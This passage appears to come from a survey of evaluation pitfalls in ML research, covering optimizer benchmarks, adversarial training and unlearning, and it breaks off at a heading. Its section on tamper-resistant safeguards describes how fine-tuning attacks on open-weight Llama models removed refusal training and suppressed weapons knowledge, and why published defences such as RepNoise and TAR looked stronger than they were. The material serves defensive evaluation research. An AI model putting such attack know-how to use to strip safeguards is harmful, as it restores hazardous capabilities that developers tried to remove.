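Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi published a similar study, *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), in the same month as the first version of Wen and colleagues' paper. They trained 2,900 models with up to 720 million parameters. At the largest size, the best optimizers were AdEMAMix, which adds a second, slower average of past gradients to AdamW, and MARS, which tries to reduce the noise in the gradient. Both beat Muon. In Wen and colleagues' sweep, Muon clearly beat MARS. Wen and colleagues did not test AdEMAMix, so the two studies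 directly contradict each other only on whether MARS beats Muon.

Wen and colleagues offer three explanations, based on what they call an initial investigation. The first is batch size. Semenov and colleagues did their most thorough tuning with batches of about 16,000 and 131,000 tokens, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. Smaller batches give noisier gradients, which should favour optimizers that reduce noise, such as MARS.

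The results of Semenov and colleagues don't fit this explanation. They found that MARS did poorly with the smallest batches and improved greatly with larger ones. It was also one of the two best optimizers at 720 million parameters, where they used batches of about a million tokens.

The second explanation, the learning rate, is more convincing. Wen and colleagues found that the best learning rates for their 520-million-parameter model were mostly between 0.004 and 0.008. They say that Semenov and colleagues used 0.001 to 0.002 for their 720-million-parameter model, carrying these values over from smaller models and leaving some optimizers untuned. Semenov and colleagues confirm that they used results from small models to guide the search on larger ones. Errors of this size can change a ranking. In one of Wen and colleagues' experiments, doubling Soap's learning rate raised its loss from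 2.899 to 2.906, the same as MARS's.

The last explanation is that Wen and colleagues tuned two learning rates for Muon runs, one for the matrices inside the network, which Muon updates, and one for the remaining weights, which AdamW updates. Semenov and colleagues list a separate learning rate among the settings they tuned for basic Muon, but not for D-Muon, a version that applies weight decay to all the weights. D-Muon did much better than basic Muon at every size where they compared the two, so they may have tuned the stronger version less thoroughly.

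The studies also used different training data and text lengths (512 tokens versus 4,096). Running each team's settings in the other team's code would help separate these causes. Until someone does, a reader can be fairly confident that tuned AdamW is hard to beat by much, but far less confident about which optimizer comes second or third.

### Four meanings of an equal tuning budget

Both teams tried to tune every method fairly, but there are several ways to define "fairly".

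The simplest way to equalize tuning is to give each method the same number of trials. This prevents a method from winning just because it had more chances at a lucky result, but it disadvantages methods with many hyperparameters. With 16 trials, a researcher can test 16 values of one hyperparameter, but only two values of each of four hyperparameters if every combination is tested.

Another option is to give each method the same amount of computation. *DeepOBS* (2019), a set of test problems for optimizers, requires this, especially when methods differ in their number of hyperparameters. An equal budget puts slow methods at a disadvantage, since a method that takes three times as long to train gets a third as many trials.

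Researchers can also search the same range of values for every method, but the result then depends on which methods' best values fall inside that range. For example, a search over weight decays from 0 to 0.2 would include AdamW's best value but miss Lion's.

Teja S, Mai and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning*, proposed including the amount of tuning in an optimizer's score. They define an optimizer as an update rule together with a probability distribution over its hyperparameters, which shows where to look for good values. They draw random settings from that distribution and score the optimizer by its expected best result at each number of trials, a curve proposed by Dodge and colleagues. An optimizer that reaches a good result after four trials gets credit for it, even if a rival does better after a hundred.

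The comparison covered nine tasks. At every tuning budget, Adam with only its learning rate tuned was the most likely to give the best result. On the classification tasks, tuning all of Adam's hyperparameters gave worse average results than tuning only the learning rate until the budget exceeded 16 trials, after which it gave better results on some tasks. The SGD variants started about 20% behind learning-rate-only Adam and narrowed the gap to about 10% as the budget grew.

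Choi and colleagues argued in 2019 that a more general optimizer should never lose to one of its own special cases if researchers tune it enough, and that realistic experiments already involve enough tuning. Teja S and colleagues reply that Choi's team chose the search range separately for each problem, which assumes knowledge that a new user wouldn't have. The teams disagree partly because Choi's team wanted to know how good an optimizer can be, while Teja S's team wanted to know how good it will be for someone with limited time.

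One weakness of the proposal is that its score can omit the work of finding good distributions. Teja S and colleagues obtained theirs from an earlier round of random search on the benchmark's tasks, which they left out of the score because they reasoned that other researchers could reuse the results. Someone who had spent a year on a new optimizer could likewise supply an excellent distribution without that year being counted.

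Schlotthauer, Kroos and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Training LLMs on a budget*, call this head start in tuning one's own method a "familiarity advantage". Published results fit this idea. Lion's developers found that it beat AdamW. Sophia's developers then found that AdamW was slightly better than Lion and that Sophia beat both.

Schlotthauer and colleagues compared AdamW, Lion and Sophia, having developed none of them. They tuned each on small models with a grid of 365 settings. Sophia had an extra hyperparameter to tune, so they tested fewer learning rates for it to keep the number of settings equal. They then trained models with 2.7 billion parameters, and the results were close. Sophia had the lowest loss, Lion took the least computing time and AdamW did best on benchmarks. Having outsiders do the tuning removes most of the advantage a method gets when the people tuning it know it best,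 although AdamW may keep some of that advantage because almost everyone in the field has years of experience with it.

### The same problem in bias mitigation

The invented jailbreak defence had the same flaw as the comparisons based on the GPT-3 recipe. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) tested real methods in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*. On seven image datasets, they compared ordinary training with 13 methods for bias mitigation, which aims to make a model work equally well for different groups of people. They allowed 100 to 200 hyperparameter searches for each method on each dataset, which included the choice between Adam and SGD.

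Many of the specialised methods did not reliably beat well-tuned ordinary training. The most consistent improvement came from RandAugment, which randomly alters the training images and was not designed to reduce bias. It improved results for both groups on the validation and test sets of all seven datasets. Another method, which retrains only a network's last layer, improved results for both groups on all seven validation sets but on only two of the test sets.

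Tan and colleagues also measured how much the results of ordinary training varied with the optimizer, batch size and model size. The optimizer caused the most variation on 23 of 35 accuracy and fairness measures. It caused more variation than model size on 24 of the 28 fairness measures. Three of the four exceptions came from Waterbirds, a dataset about birds and backgrounds rather than people.

In a test on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, models were trained to recognise wavy hair. The gap in accuracy between men and women was 7.89 points with Adam and 6.76 with SGD. Adding a fairness penalty to the loss reduced the gap to 5.90. Compared with an Adam baseline, the reduction would have been 1.99 points, but switching ordinary training from Adam to SGD would have achieved 1.13 of those.

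On other datasets, the effect of the optimizer is harder to separate from chance. For one set of skin images, the gap ranged from 3.40 to 5.27 points across four optimizers, while repeated runs with the same optimizer had a standard deviation of 1.1 to 3.2 points. These experiments used small image classifiers, so they don't show how much the optimizer matters when researchers train a language model to refuse harmful requests.

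## Adversarial training: new algorithms matched by stopping early

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. With images, the alteration is usually too small for a person to notice. Much of the research on defences uses CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny colour photographs in ten classes, with 10,000 of the photographs set aside for testing. In the usual setup, the attacker can change each colour value of each pixel by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

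Adversarial training is one of the strongest known defences. It trains the model on altered images, with the objective

min_θ Σᵢ max_{δ∈Δ} ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a training image, yᵢ is its correct label, f_θ is the network with weights θ, ℓ is the loss, δ is the alteration to the image, and Δ is the set of allowed alterations. The inner maximization finds the alteration to each image that most increases the loss. The outer minimization finds the weights that give the lowest loss on the altered images.

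Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so researchers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts from a random alteration and computes how the loss would change with each pixel value. It moves every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, brings any value that has passed the limit back to it, and repeats, often ten times. Researchers usually test the finished model with a similar attack. Robust error is the share of test images the model gets wrong under attack, and robust accuracy is the share it gets right.

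### The gain that came from stopping early

TRADES, a 2019 method, adds a penalty when the model's predictions for the original and altered images differ. Its developers reported a robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, which researchers generally regarded as a large improvement over standard adversarial training.

In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020), Rice, Wong and Kolter reran the standard method and tracked its robust error on the test images. The learning rate first dropped at epoch 100 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), and shortly afterward the error fell to 43.2%. The error then rose for most of the remaining training and ended at 51.4%. The model kept improving on attacked training images while it got worse on attacked test images. They found the same pattern on three other image datasets, where the final error under the same type of attack was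 6.6 to 22.8 percentage points above the lowest.

They also ran TRADES to the end, and it got worse too.

| Method | Robust error at best checkpoint | Robust error at end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| TRADES (rerun) | 44.1% | 50.6% |

The published code for TRADES stopped training at epoch 76, one epoch after the learning rate dropped, while standard adversarial training originally ran for 200 epochs with no early stopping. The usual comparison was therefore between a TRADES model that was stopped early (first column) and a standard model that was not (second column), which gives a gap of about eight points. Within either column, the two methods are less than one point apart.

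An ablation that kept the TRADES training schedule but swapped its loss for the standard one would have revealed this. But few researchers would have thought of the stopping time as a component. In ordinary training, test performance tends to keep improving, so researchers usually train for as long as possible.

The figures of 43.2% and 43.4% come from slightly different versions of the attack. With the network and attack from the TRADES paper, early-stopped standard training had an error of 42.3%, and TRADES had 43.4%. With Rice and colleagues' own, slightly stronger attack, the errors were 43.2% for standard training and 45.0% for TRADES. Standard training's error was one to two points lower in both comparisons.

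### Checkpoints chosen on the test set

Rice and colleagues chose these best checkpoints by their test-set scores, and they say the published TRADES result was chosen the same way. To see how much this mattered, they used 1,000 held-out training images to decide when to stop training a smaller network. The checkpoint chosen this way had a robust error of 46.9% on the test set, compared with 46.7% for the checkpoint that did best there.

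So choosing the checkpoint on the test set gained only 0.2 points, partly because the test set is large. With 10,000 images, a score near 47% has a standard error of about 0.5 points, and the checkpoints share much of that error because they are scored on the same images. With 200 jailbreak prompts, the standard error would be about 3.5 points, so choosing a checkpoint on the test prompts could inflate the result much more. The experiment also covers only one team choosing a checkpoint, not the whole field reusing the same 10,000 images for years.

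### Weight decay changed the ranking

Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, noticed that Rice and colleagues' baseline was much stronger than the original one even without early stopping. They went through the papers and code of 21 adversarial training methods and found that the basic settings varied widely. Training lasted between 30 and 300 epochs, batch sizes ranged from 32 to 256, and only two methods stopped early. Four used a weight decay of 0.0001, nine used 0.0002 and eight used 0.0005.

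The choice among these weight decay values had a large effect on standard adversarial training, even though the values look close. AutoAttack, in the last column, is a stronger test that combines four attacks.

| Weight decay | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy, 10-step PGD | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.87% | 49.45% | 46.43% |
| 0.0002 | 86.14% | 52.08% | 48.72% |
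| 0.0005 | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |

Robust accuracy under PGD rose by more than seven points from the first row to the last, while accuracy on unaltered images hardly changed. A researcher who tuned weight decay for accuracy on unaltered images would have had no reason to prefer one value over another.

TRADES used a weight decay of 0.0002, and Rice and colleagues used 0.0005. The two teams also differed in how they started the PGD attack and how they handled one of the network's internal rescaling steps. Pang and colleagues estimated the combined effect of these defaults at about five points, and weight decay alone accounts for 4.5 in the table. Rice and colleagues had tested several weight decays, but 0.0005 was the lowest, so they did not try the values that 13 of the 21 methods used.

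This difference had favoured standard training in the comparison with TRADES. Under AutoAttack, on the same network, standard training with a weight decay of 0.0005 had a robust accuracy of 52.19%. TRADES had 51.54% with its original 0.0002 and 53.80% with 0.0005. Standard training is ahead by 0.7 points if each method keeps its own default, but TRADES is ahead by 1.6 if both use 0.0005. The standard deviation for the retuned TRADES across five seeds was 0.10 points, so its lead is probably not due to chance, although Pang and colleagues give only one result for standard training. The penalty in TRADES does seem to help, but by much less than the eight points it first appeared to gain.

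On a larger network, the retuned TRADES reached 54.39%, a new best on the AutoAttack leaderboard for methods without extra training data. The previous best was 53.74%, from an earlier method by Pang's group. The next three methods scored between 52.84% and 53.51%, so the top five were within 1.6 points of each other, while changing the weight decay of standard training could move its score by 5.8 points.

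Poor tuning hid a real gain here, whereas in the optimizer comparisons it mostly created false ones. Anyone who dropped TRADES after reading Rice and colleagues would have given up a method that, with one setting changed, was the best available. The size of the improvement is less certain. Under a nearly identical limit on the alterations, the retuned model averaged 54.28%, which was 2.4 points above Pang and colleagues' rerun of the original settings but only 1.2 points above the model the TRADES team released.

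### Defences that only beat weak attacks

Robust accuracy also depends on the attack. If PGD fails to find a damaging alteration, the model may be robust, or PGD may have searched badly.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference that were claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the model. Seven relied on what the paper calls obfuscated gradients. PGD uses the gradient to determine which way to move each pixel, and these defences made the gradient missing, random or unusable, so PGD could not find the damaging alterations that still existed.

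Athalye and colleagues found a way around each problem. If a defence cleaned up the image with a step that had no gradient, they ran the step as normal but used a smooth approximation of it to compute the gradient. If a defence had random steps, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. If gradients vanished or exploded in a long chain of computation, they rewrote the search in terms of different variables. The new attacks broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly. Accuracy under attack fell to 0% for four defences, 5% and 9% for two others, and 55% for the one that was partly broken. These figures are for each defence alone, although some of the papers had combined theirs with adversarial training. Standard adversarial training, which was among the nine defences, kept an accuracy of 47%, in line with the original claims.

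An ablation table built on a weak attack is worthless for defences that block the gradient. Suppose one such defence includes a step that rounds pixel values. Under PGD, which needs the gradient, robust accuracy appears to be 60% with the rounding and drops to 5% without it. The table would show rounding adding 55 points of robustness, when it had only made PGD fail. More seeds and better tuning would not help, because the same gap would appear every time.

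Milder versions of this error are harder to spot. Pang and colleagues tested a method that cuts the attack short when generating training examples. One version raised accuracy on unaltered images by 2.7 points and lowered robust accuracy under 10-step PGD by only 0.2 points, which looks like a very good trade. Under AutoAttack, however, robust accuracy fell by 2.4 points.

A stronger attack can also reverse a ranking. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared over twenty methods, most of them designed to reduce the compute needed for adversarial training. One was SSAT, which makes its training examples with a single gradient step instead of many. On CIFAR-10, SSAT beat standard adversarial training 51.5% to 46.3% under 50-step PGD but lost 38.3% to 44.3% under AutoAttack.

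Croce and Hein released AutoAttack in 2020. It has no settings for the user to choose, so a team can't weaken the test by tuning the attack badly. Two of its four attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step sizes, and another is a random search that doesn't use gradients. Croce and Hein ran it on dozens of published defences and ranked the results on a public leaderboard. The released TRADES model had a reported robust accuracy of 56.6% but scored 53.1% against AutoAttack.

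### Gains that held up

Rice and colleagues tried five common remedies for overfitting on the smaller network, and only extra training data clearly improved on early stopping alone, which had given a robust error of 46.9%. The other four, two penalties on large weights and two ways of altering the training images, reached between 46.3% and 48.6% at their best checkpoints. Adding 500,000 unlabelled photographs, with labels supplied by an ordinary classifier, reduced the error to 40.2%.

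The 40.2% error again came from the checkpoint that did best on the test set. The error averaged 47.1% over the last five epochs and varied between epochs with a standard deviation of about four points. The size of the test set would explain a standard deviation of only 0.5 points, so most of the variation must come from real differences between checkpoints, and researchers could use a held-out set to find a good one.

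Later work has used generated images in place of photographs. Pan and Yao write that leading models increasingly train on hundreds of millions of them. They warn that at this scale training images can become hard to distinguish from test images, which may inflate the scores.

Averaging a model's weights over training also helped. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, it raised the robust accuracy of standard adversarial training under AutoAttack from 44.3% to 50.5% on CIFAR-10, and by 5.5 and 2.7 points on two harder datasets. These figures are averages over three seeds. The researchers used held-out images to choose every checkpoint, so the gain comes on top of early stopping.

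This affects the paper's conclusion that fast single-step methods can "match or surpass" standard adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the best of them scored 50.1%, almost six points above the standard method without weight averaging but slightly below it with averaging. The second comparison is the fair one because the single-step methods in the benchmark also used weight averaging. Several of them still came within a point of the averaged baseline in less than half the training time.

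Pan and Yao ran the benchmark because the main public leaderboard, RobustBench, mixes different networks, training schedules and amounts of data, which makes it hard to tell what an algorithm contributes. They gave every method the same network and settings. Shared settings can still suit some methods better than others, as happened with Lion and AdamW, although Pan and Yao argue that their approach favours no method. LIET, a method from their own group, was the best single-step method on two of the three datasets.

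RobustBench also ranks models at one fixed size of alteration. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, varied that size and found that nearly every defence changed rank. On CIFAR-10, with a limit on the total size of the alteration instead of on each pixel, 17 defences moved by at least five places. Their combinations of attacks matched or beat AutoAttack on most of the 13 defences they used for testing, so even AutoAttack can overstate robustness.

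### How much tuning the baselines received

*SORA* gives enough detail for readers to check its statement about the time spent on baselines. SORA is a single-step method that adjusts the size of its step during training. Its developers tried 27 combinations of its three hyperparameters on each of three datasets, including PathMNIST, a set of medical images of bowel tissue. They also reported searches for five rival methods on PathMNIST, with five to ten settings each. They therefore tried more settings for SORA than for any one rival, even if they spent as much time on the rivals.

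In the printed searches, N-FGSM, one of the rivals, had a robust accuracy of 18.8% on PathMNIST with its default settings and 37.1% with the best ones, both under 10-step PGD. The main comparison uses the default settings, so SORA, at 43.6%, leads by about 25 points. Its lead over the tuned version would be 6.5 points.

SORA's developers argue that a fast method shouldn't need retuning for each dataset, and N-FGSM's best settings for PathMNIST lower its CIFAR-10 score by nine points. That is reasonable, but they had used PathMNIST to calibrate two of SORA's own hyperparameters. TissueMNIST, a set of kidney-cell images, is a fairer test because they tuned nothing on it. N-FGSM scored 48.2% there under AutoAttack, and SORA scored 47.1% on the same type of network. SORA's fixed settings seem to work across datasets, but its large lead on PathMNIST overstates its advantage over N-FGSM.

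The paper's ablation, also on PathMNIST, gives no error bars. Removing the random sampling of step sizes lowered robust accuracy by only 0.2 points, far less than the standard deviation of 1.7 across three seeds, so the ablation is no evidence that random sampling helps. Removing the adaptive step size lowered robust accuracy from 45.6% to 17.2%. These scores were measured with PGD, which can greatly overstate robustness on this dataset, where another single-step method scored 23.8% under PGD but 1.9% under AutoAttack. The full method scored 35.5% under AutoAttack, and the version without the adaptive step size would almost certainly score no higher there than its 17.2% under PGD, so the adaptive step size probably adds at least 18 points on PathMNIST.

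## Tamper-resistant safeguards: results that changed with the random seed

Adversarial training protects a model against people who can only change its input. When a developer publishes a model's weights, as Meta does with its Llama models, anyone can download the model and change it by fine-tuning. A few steps of fine-tuning are often enough to undo its training to refuse harmful requests. The developer can't monitor or block these users, so any protection has to be in the weights.

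A tamper-resistant safeguard is a change to a model's weights that is meant to survive later fine-tuning, or at least to make an attack require far more resources. A claim of tamper resistance should state the limits of the attacks it covers. Qi and colleagues compare such a claim to the TL-15 rating for safes, which certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes.

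### Two defences from 2024

RepNoise, short for representation noising, comes from a team led by Domenic Rosati. It changes a model's representations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes from a text. Its training minimises

L = L_retain − α · L_harm + β · L_noise

L_retain, the ordinary loss on harmless text, keeps the model useful. The second term raises the loss on harmful answers. The third pushes the representations of harmful text towards random noise, so that they hold little that an attacker can use. α and β weight the last two terms. Rosati's team applied RepNoise to Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small chat model. They reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples, but noted that high learning rates could break the defence.

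Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced TAR (tampering attack resistance), which extends adversarial training from inputs to weights. In their main experiments, they tried to remove knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The first stage of TAR scrambles the representations of hazardous text, much as RepNoise does. The second stage repeatedly simulates a short fine-tuning attack and adjusts the starting weights so that the attack fails. Its objective is

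min_θ λ · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + L_retain(θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, and attack(θ) is those weights after a simulated attack. L_TR is low if the attacked model still lacks the hazardous knowledge, E is the average over simulated attacks, and λ sets how much resistance counts relative to ordinary ability.

The test was WMDP, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for weapons knowledge. Guessing scores 25%, and the undefended model scored 70.5% on the biology questions. In the first version of the paper, TAR averaged 31.3% after attacks, compared with 57% to 60% for four other defences.

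### 28 attacks and one order of the data

That average covered tests against what Tamirisa and colleagues called 28 adversaries. Qi and colleagues point out that 20 of them differed only in their hyperparameters, using the same fine-tuning method on the same biology dataset. The other eight used three other datasets.

Two of the 28 attacks used a different kind of fine-tuning, and both largely broke TAR. The original paper reported this, but its main table gave only the mean, which two successful attacks barely change. If 26 attacks leave a model at 25% and two raise it to 65%, the mean is still below 28%.

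The list of attacks also wasn't a fully independent test, because some of the attacks had already guided TAR's design. Tamirisa and colleagues added these attacks to the list because the attacks had broken earlier versions of TAR, and then included a similar one in training. This is a sensible way to improve a defence, and in a later version of the paper it cut the score after that type of attack from 58.7% to 29.7%.

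A broad sweep gives some protection against lucky results if its runs are independent. If each of 28 attacks independently has a 30% chance of success, the chance that all of them fail is about 1 in 20,000. The attacks in this sweep varied the hyperparameters widely but hardly varied the order of the data. Tamirisa and colleagues later found that the data-loading software had been replacing their seeds with a default one, so the test attacks presented the data only in orders that had already come up while TAR was training.

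### Five seeds on the released models

Qi and colleagues ran both teams' attack code on their released models with the original settings, repeating each attack with five seeds. For RepNoise, the only change was to shuffle the fine-tuning data. The original code had shuffling switched off and always picked the model's most likely next token, so every rerun would have given the same number, which could easily be mistaken for a stable defence.

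With shuffling on, the published RepNoise results fell within the range of the five runs. But at two of the three learning rates, the most harmful of the five models was almost as harmful as an undefended model after the same attack.

Researchers repeated three of the published attacks on TAR, running each one five times. The TAR model scored near 25% on the biology test before the attacks, and the undefended model scored about 71%. The original paper had reported that two of the attacks failed completely and that the third raised the score to about 45%. Those results fell within the range of the new runs, but the best run of each attack scored above 60%.

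The choice of questions can't explain a spread this large. The biology test has 1,273 questions, so a score near 25% has a standard error of only about 1.2 points. The fine-tuned models therefore differed from each other, and the main difference between the runs was the order of the data.

### Why the worst run counts

A developer choosing between two optimizers wants to know which does better on average, but an attacker can repeat an attack with different seeds and keep whichever model works. Because the defender can't control the seed, Qi and colleagues recommend reporting a defence's worst result across several seeds.

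Suppose an attack raises a model's score to 65% in 30% of runs and leaves it at 25% in the rest. An attacker would need only about three attempts, on average, to get a model that scores 65%. Reporting only the mean score, 37%, would make the defence look mostly effective.

A test with few runs can easily miss an attack that succeeds only with some random seeds. If the attack succeeds with probability p on each run, the chance that n independent runs all fail is (1 − p)^n.

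| Number of runs | Chance of missing an attack that works 30% of the time | Chance of missing one that works 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 90% |
| 5 | 17% | 59% |
| 10 | 3% | 35% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 12% |

One run of this attack would miss the problem 70% of the time, and five runs would miss it 17% of the time. Five failures in a row are therefore weak evidence of safety. At the usual 95% confidence level, they rule out only success rates above about 45%. (Comparing the means of two methods takes a different calculation.)

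Reporting the worst run introduces little winner's curse here, because the attacker has that fine-tuned model and, with 1,273 questions, very little of its score above 60% is luck. Selection would matter more on a test with only a hundred questions, and the researchers would need to check the selected model on new questions.

The worst result also depends on the number of runs. The worst of 20 runs will usually look worse than the worst of five runs against the same defence, so a paper should report both how many runs there were and how many broke the defence. A defence that fails in one run out of a hundred could still be useful, since an attacker would need about a hundred runs on average to succeed. Qi and colleagues accept that some defences may increase the average effort an attack takes, but they tested only the worst case.

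TAR's training doesn't optimise for the worst case either. It minimises an average over simulated attacks, so a rare attack that succeeds completely adds little to the objective. Adversarial training for images, by contrast, minimises the loss under the most damaging alteration it can find.

### Training code, prompt format and test data

Changing the software had effects as large as changing the seed. Each team had written its own program for fine-tuning attacks. When Qi and colleagues replaced these programs with a widely used standard one and kept the same hyperparameters, RepNoise gave no visible protection, and the attacks on TAR became more consistent. A small change to the settings of one published attack on TAR also made that attack succeed reliably, without noticeably more computation.

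The RepNoise code had other faults. Its attacks trained the model partly on the blank tokens that pad short texts to a standard length, which may have weakened the attacks. About 75% of the test questions also appeared in the data used to train and attack the defence. Qi and colleagues repeated the test with separate data and again found no significant difference between the defended and undefended models.

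The first TAR release still had the hazardous knowledge it was meant to suppress, and an attacker could get it without changing the weights. The standard WMDP test failed to detect this knowledge. It presents each question as plain text and checks which of the letters A to D the model rates most likely. The model scored close to 25% this way. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the model's normal chat format and had people or GPT-4o read the full answers, it scored above 45%.

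Fine-tuning on harmless data also restored much of the harmful ability in both RepNoise and TAR models, even though the data contained none of the material that the defences were supposed to have removed.

Qi and colleagues also looked into why TAR had resisted some attacks. The first few steps of those attacks produced extremely large gradients, which they suspect changed the weights so much that the model stopped working properly. If so, TAR resembles the image defences that blocked the attacker's gradient without making the model robust. This would also help explain why the seed mattered so much, since small details could determine whether a run recovers from such a large early change.

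### Costs that the original tests missed

A safeguard could pass any test of hazardous knowledge by ruining the model, so its developers also have to show that the model still works. In their main experiments, Tamirisa and colleagues measured this with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and reported a moderate loss. Qi and colleagues ran more tests on the two releases of the biology model. The figures are percentages.

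| Test | No defence | First TAR release | Second TAR release |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| HEx-PHI (harmful requests answered) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 18.8 |

The model lost about ten points on MMLU. The second release fell from 74.4% to 4.8% on school mathematics, mainly because it often wrote nonsense. Qi and colleagues scored MMLU by comparing the probabilities of the four answer letters, so a model could do fairly well even if it couldn't write a coherent sentence. These figures favor TAR because each is the better of the scores from two prompt formats.

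Both releases also answered more harmful requests than the original model, perhaps because the new training had weakened the old training to refuse. The second release had trouble with harmless biology too, answering "What is microbiology?" with a string of unrelated word fragments in several languages.

### The corrected version of TAR

Tamirisa and colleagues traced the prompt-format problem to the data meant to preserve the model's ordinary abilities. It contained much of the material that TAR was supposed to remove, so the training had been both teaching and suppressing the same knowledge. They cleaned the data and retrained with the same method and hyperparameters. Qi and colleagues confirmed that the biology score of this second release no longer jumped in the chat format.

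Tamirisa and colleagues also fixed the seed problem and saw the same variability as Qi and colleagues. In five repeats of one attack, TAR held up consistently for the first 500 steps of fine-tuning, but then the runs diverged. The first version of the paper had claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps. The revised version tests 26 attacks on the biology model with three seeds each, and the attacks run for 500 steps by default. The average score after attacks is 35.2%, compared with 31.3% before.

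This claim is narrower and better supported. But it covers the period in which TAR was already known to be stable, and an attacker can continue past that period. The revised results are also averages over the three seeds, so they still don't show how often an attack succeeds.

The revised paper includes an ablation of TAR's two stages on the biology task. The figures are again percentages.

| Variant | General knowledge | Hazardous biology before attacks | Hazardous biology after attacks (mean) |
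|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| First stage only | 59.7 | 27.3 | 61.6 |
| Second stage only | 62.5 | 47.3 | 35.5 |
| Both stages | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |

Tamirisa and colleagues conclude that both stages are critical for tamper resistance. The evidence for the second stage is strong, since without it the score after attacks rises to 61.6%. But removing the first stage changes that score by only 0.3 points, far less than changing the random seed can. The first stage instead lowers the score before any attack, from 47.3% to 28.1%, and it also lowers general knowledge by 7.8 points.

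The third row also shows a weakness in averaging over attacks. The model with only the second stage scored 47.3% on hazardous biology before the attacks and lower, on average, after them. The average attack therefore damaged the knowledge it was meant to recover, and an attacker would have got a higher score by using the model unmodified.

### How far the re-evaluation goes

Qi and colleagues examined only two defences, RepNoise and TAR. For TAR, they examined only the biology models because its developers had released no others. They chose these defences partly because both papers stated clearly which attacks they covered and what would count as failure, so they did not examine papers with vaguer claims. They consulted both teams to check that they had reproduced the methods correctly.

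They also describe both defences as early progress and say that later versions may be more durable. TAR made some attacks less reliable. Their main point is that such defences are hard to evaluate, and they ask developers to claim only the protection they have tested.

### TamperBench

Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) later tested many more models in *TAMPERBENCH*. They ran nine kinds of tampering against 21 open-weight models, five of which had added defences. For each combination of model and attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the most damaging one. A language model graded the answers to harmful requests from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a specific and convincing answer. They excluded any attack that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by more than 10%, since a broken model is of little use to an attacker.

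Every model had at least one attack that raised its harmfulness above 0.74. Each result is the highest of 40 noisy scores, so the figures are probably a little too high. But the comparison between models is fair because the undefended models had the same number of trials.

The released TAR model did better than most, with a worst result 0.12 lower than the 0.88 of the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct. But before any attack, it scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Some of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, but a more lenient grader still gave it only 24%. The attack score is higher when answers are specific and convincing, so some of TAR's apparent resistance may just reflect a less capable model. TamperBench tests refusals, whereas TAR's main claim was about hazardous knowledge, so these results don't directly repeat the original experiment.

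Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defences, including TAR, and applied each to three models. None withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. TAR reduced average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

This comparison gave the attacks far more tuning than the defences, which ran at the default settings from their original papers. Hossain and colleagues therefore tuned two of the defences against a weakened attack, then searched again for the best attacks on the tuned versions. The default settings had hidden some real protection against the weakened attack. In the best case, tuning a defence called Booster reduced harmfulness on one model from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, harmfulness stayed at 0.82 or higher for every defence and setting they tried.

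They also cite a 2025 review which found that papers on these defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps. When independent teams tested them, the best defences lasted for several hundred steps.

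## Unlearning: rankings that flip with a shared learning rate

TAR's first stage scrambles hazardous knowledge, so it is a form of unlearning, which means removing chosen knowledge from a trained model while keeping the rest. Developers also want to use unlearning to remove personal data and copyrighted books, because retraining without them usually costs too much.

An unlearning experiment uses two sets of data. The forget set contains what the model should lose, and the retain set contains what it should keep. Many methods fine-tune the model to minimise

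L = L_forget + λ · L_retain

L_forget falls as the model gets worse on the forget set, while L_retain falls as the model does better on the retain set or stays closer to the original model there. λ sets how much L_retain counts. The two goals conflict because the same weights store both kinds of knowledge. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) describes raising the learning rate as a simple way to lower accuracy on the forget set, but says this often "breaks" the model.

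Six methods matter here:

- Gradient difference raises the loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set.
- KL minimisation also raises the loss on the forget set, but on the retain set it penalises any change in the model's output probabilities.
- NPO (negative preference optimisation) raises the forget loss too, and pushes less hard once that loss has climbed above its original level.
- RMU works inside the network. It pushes one layer's representations of forget-set material towards a random vector and holds those of retain-set material in place.
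- SCRUB trains the model to disagree with a frozen copy of itself on the forget set and to agree with it on the retain set.
- IDK replaces the forget-set answers with "I don't know" and trains on those.

### A different winner at each learning rate

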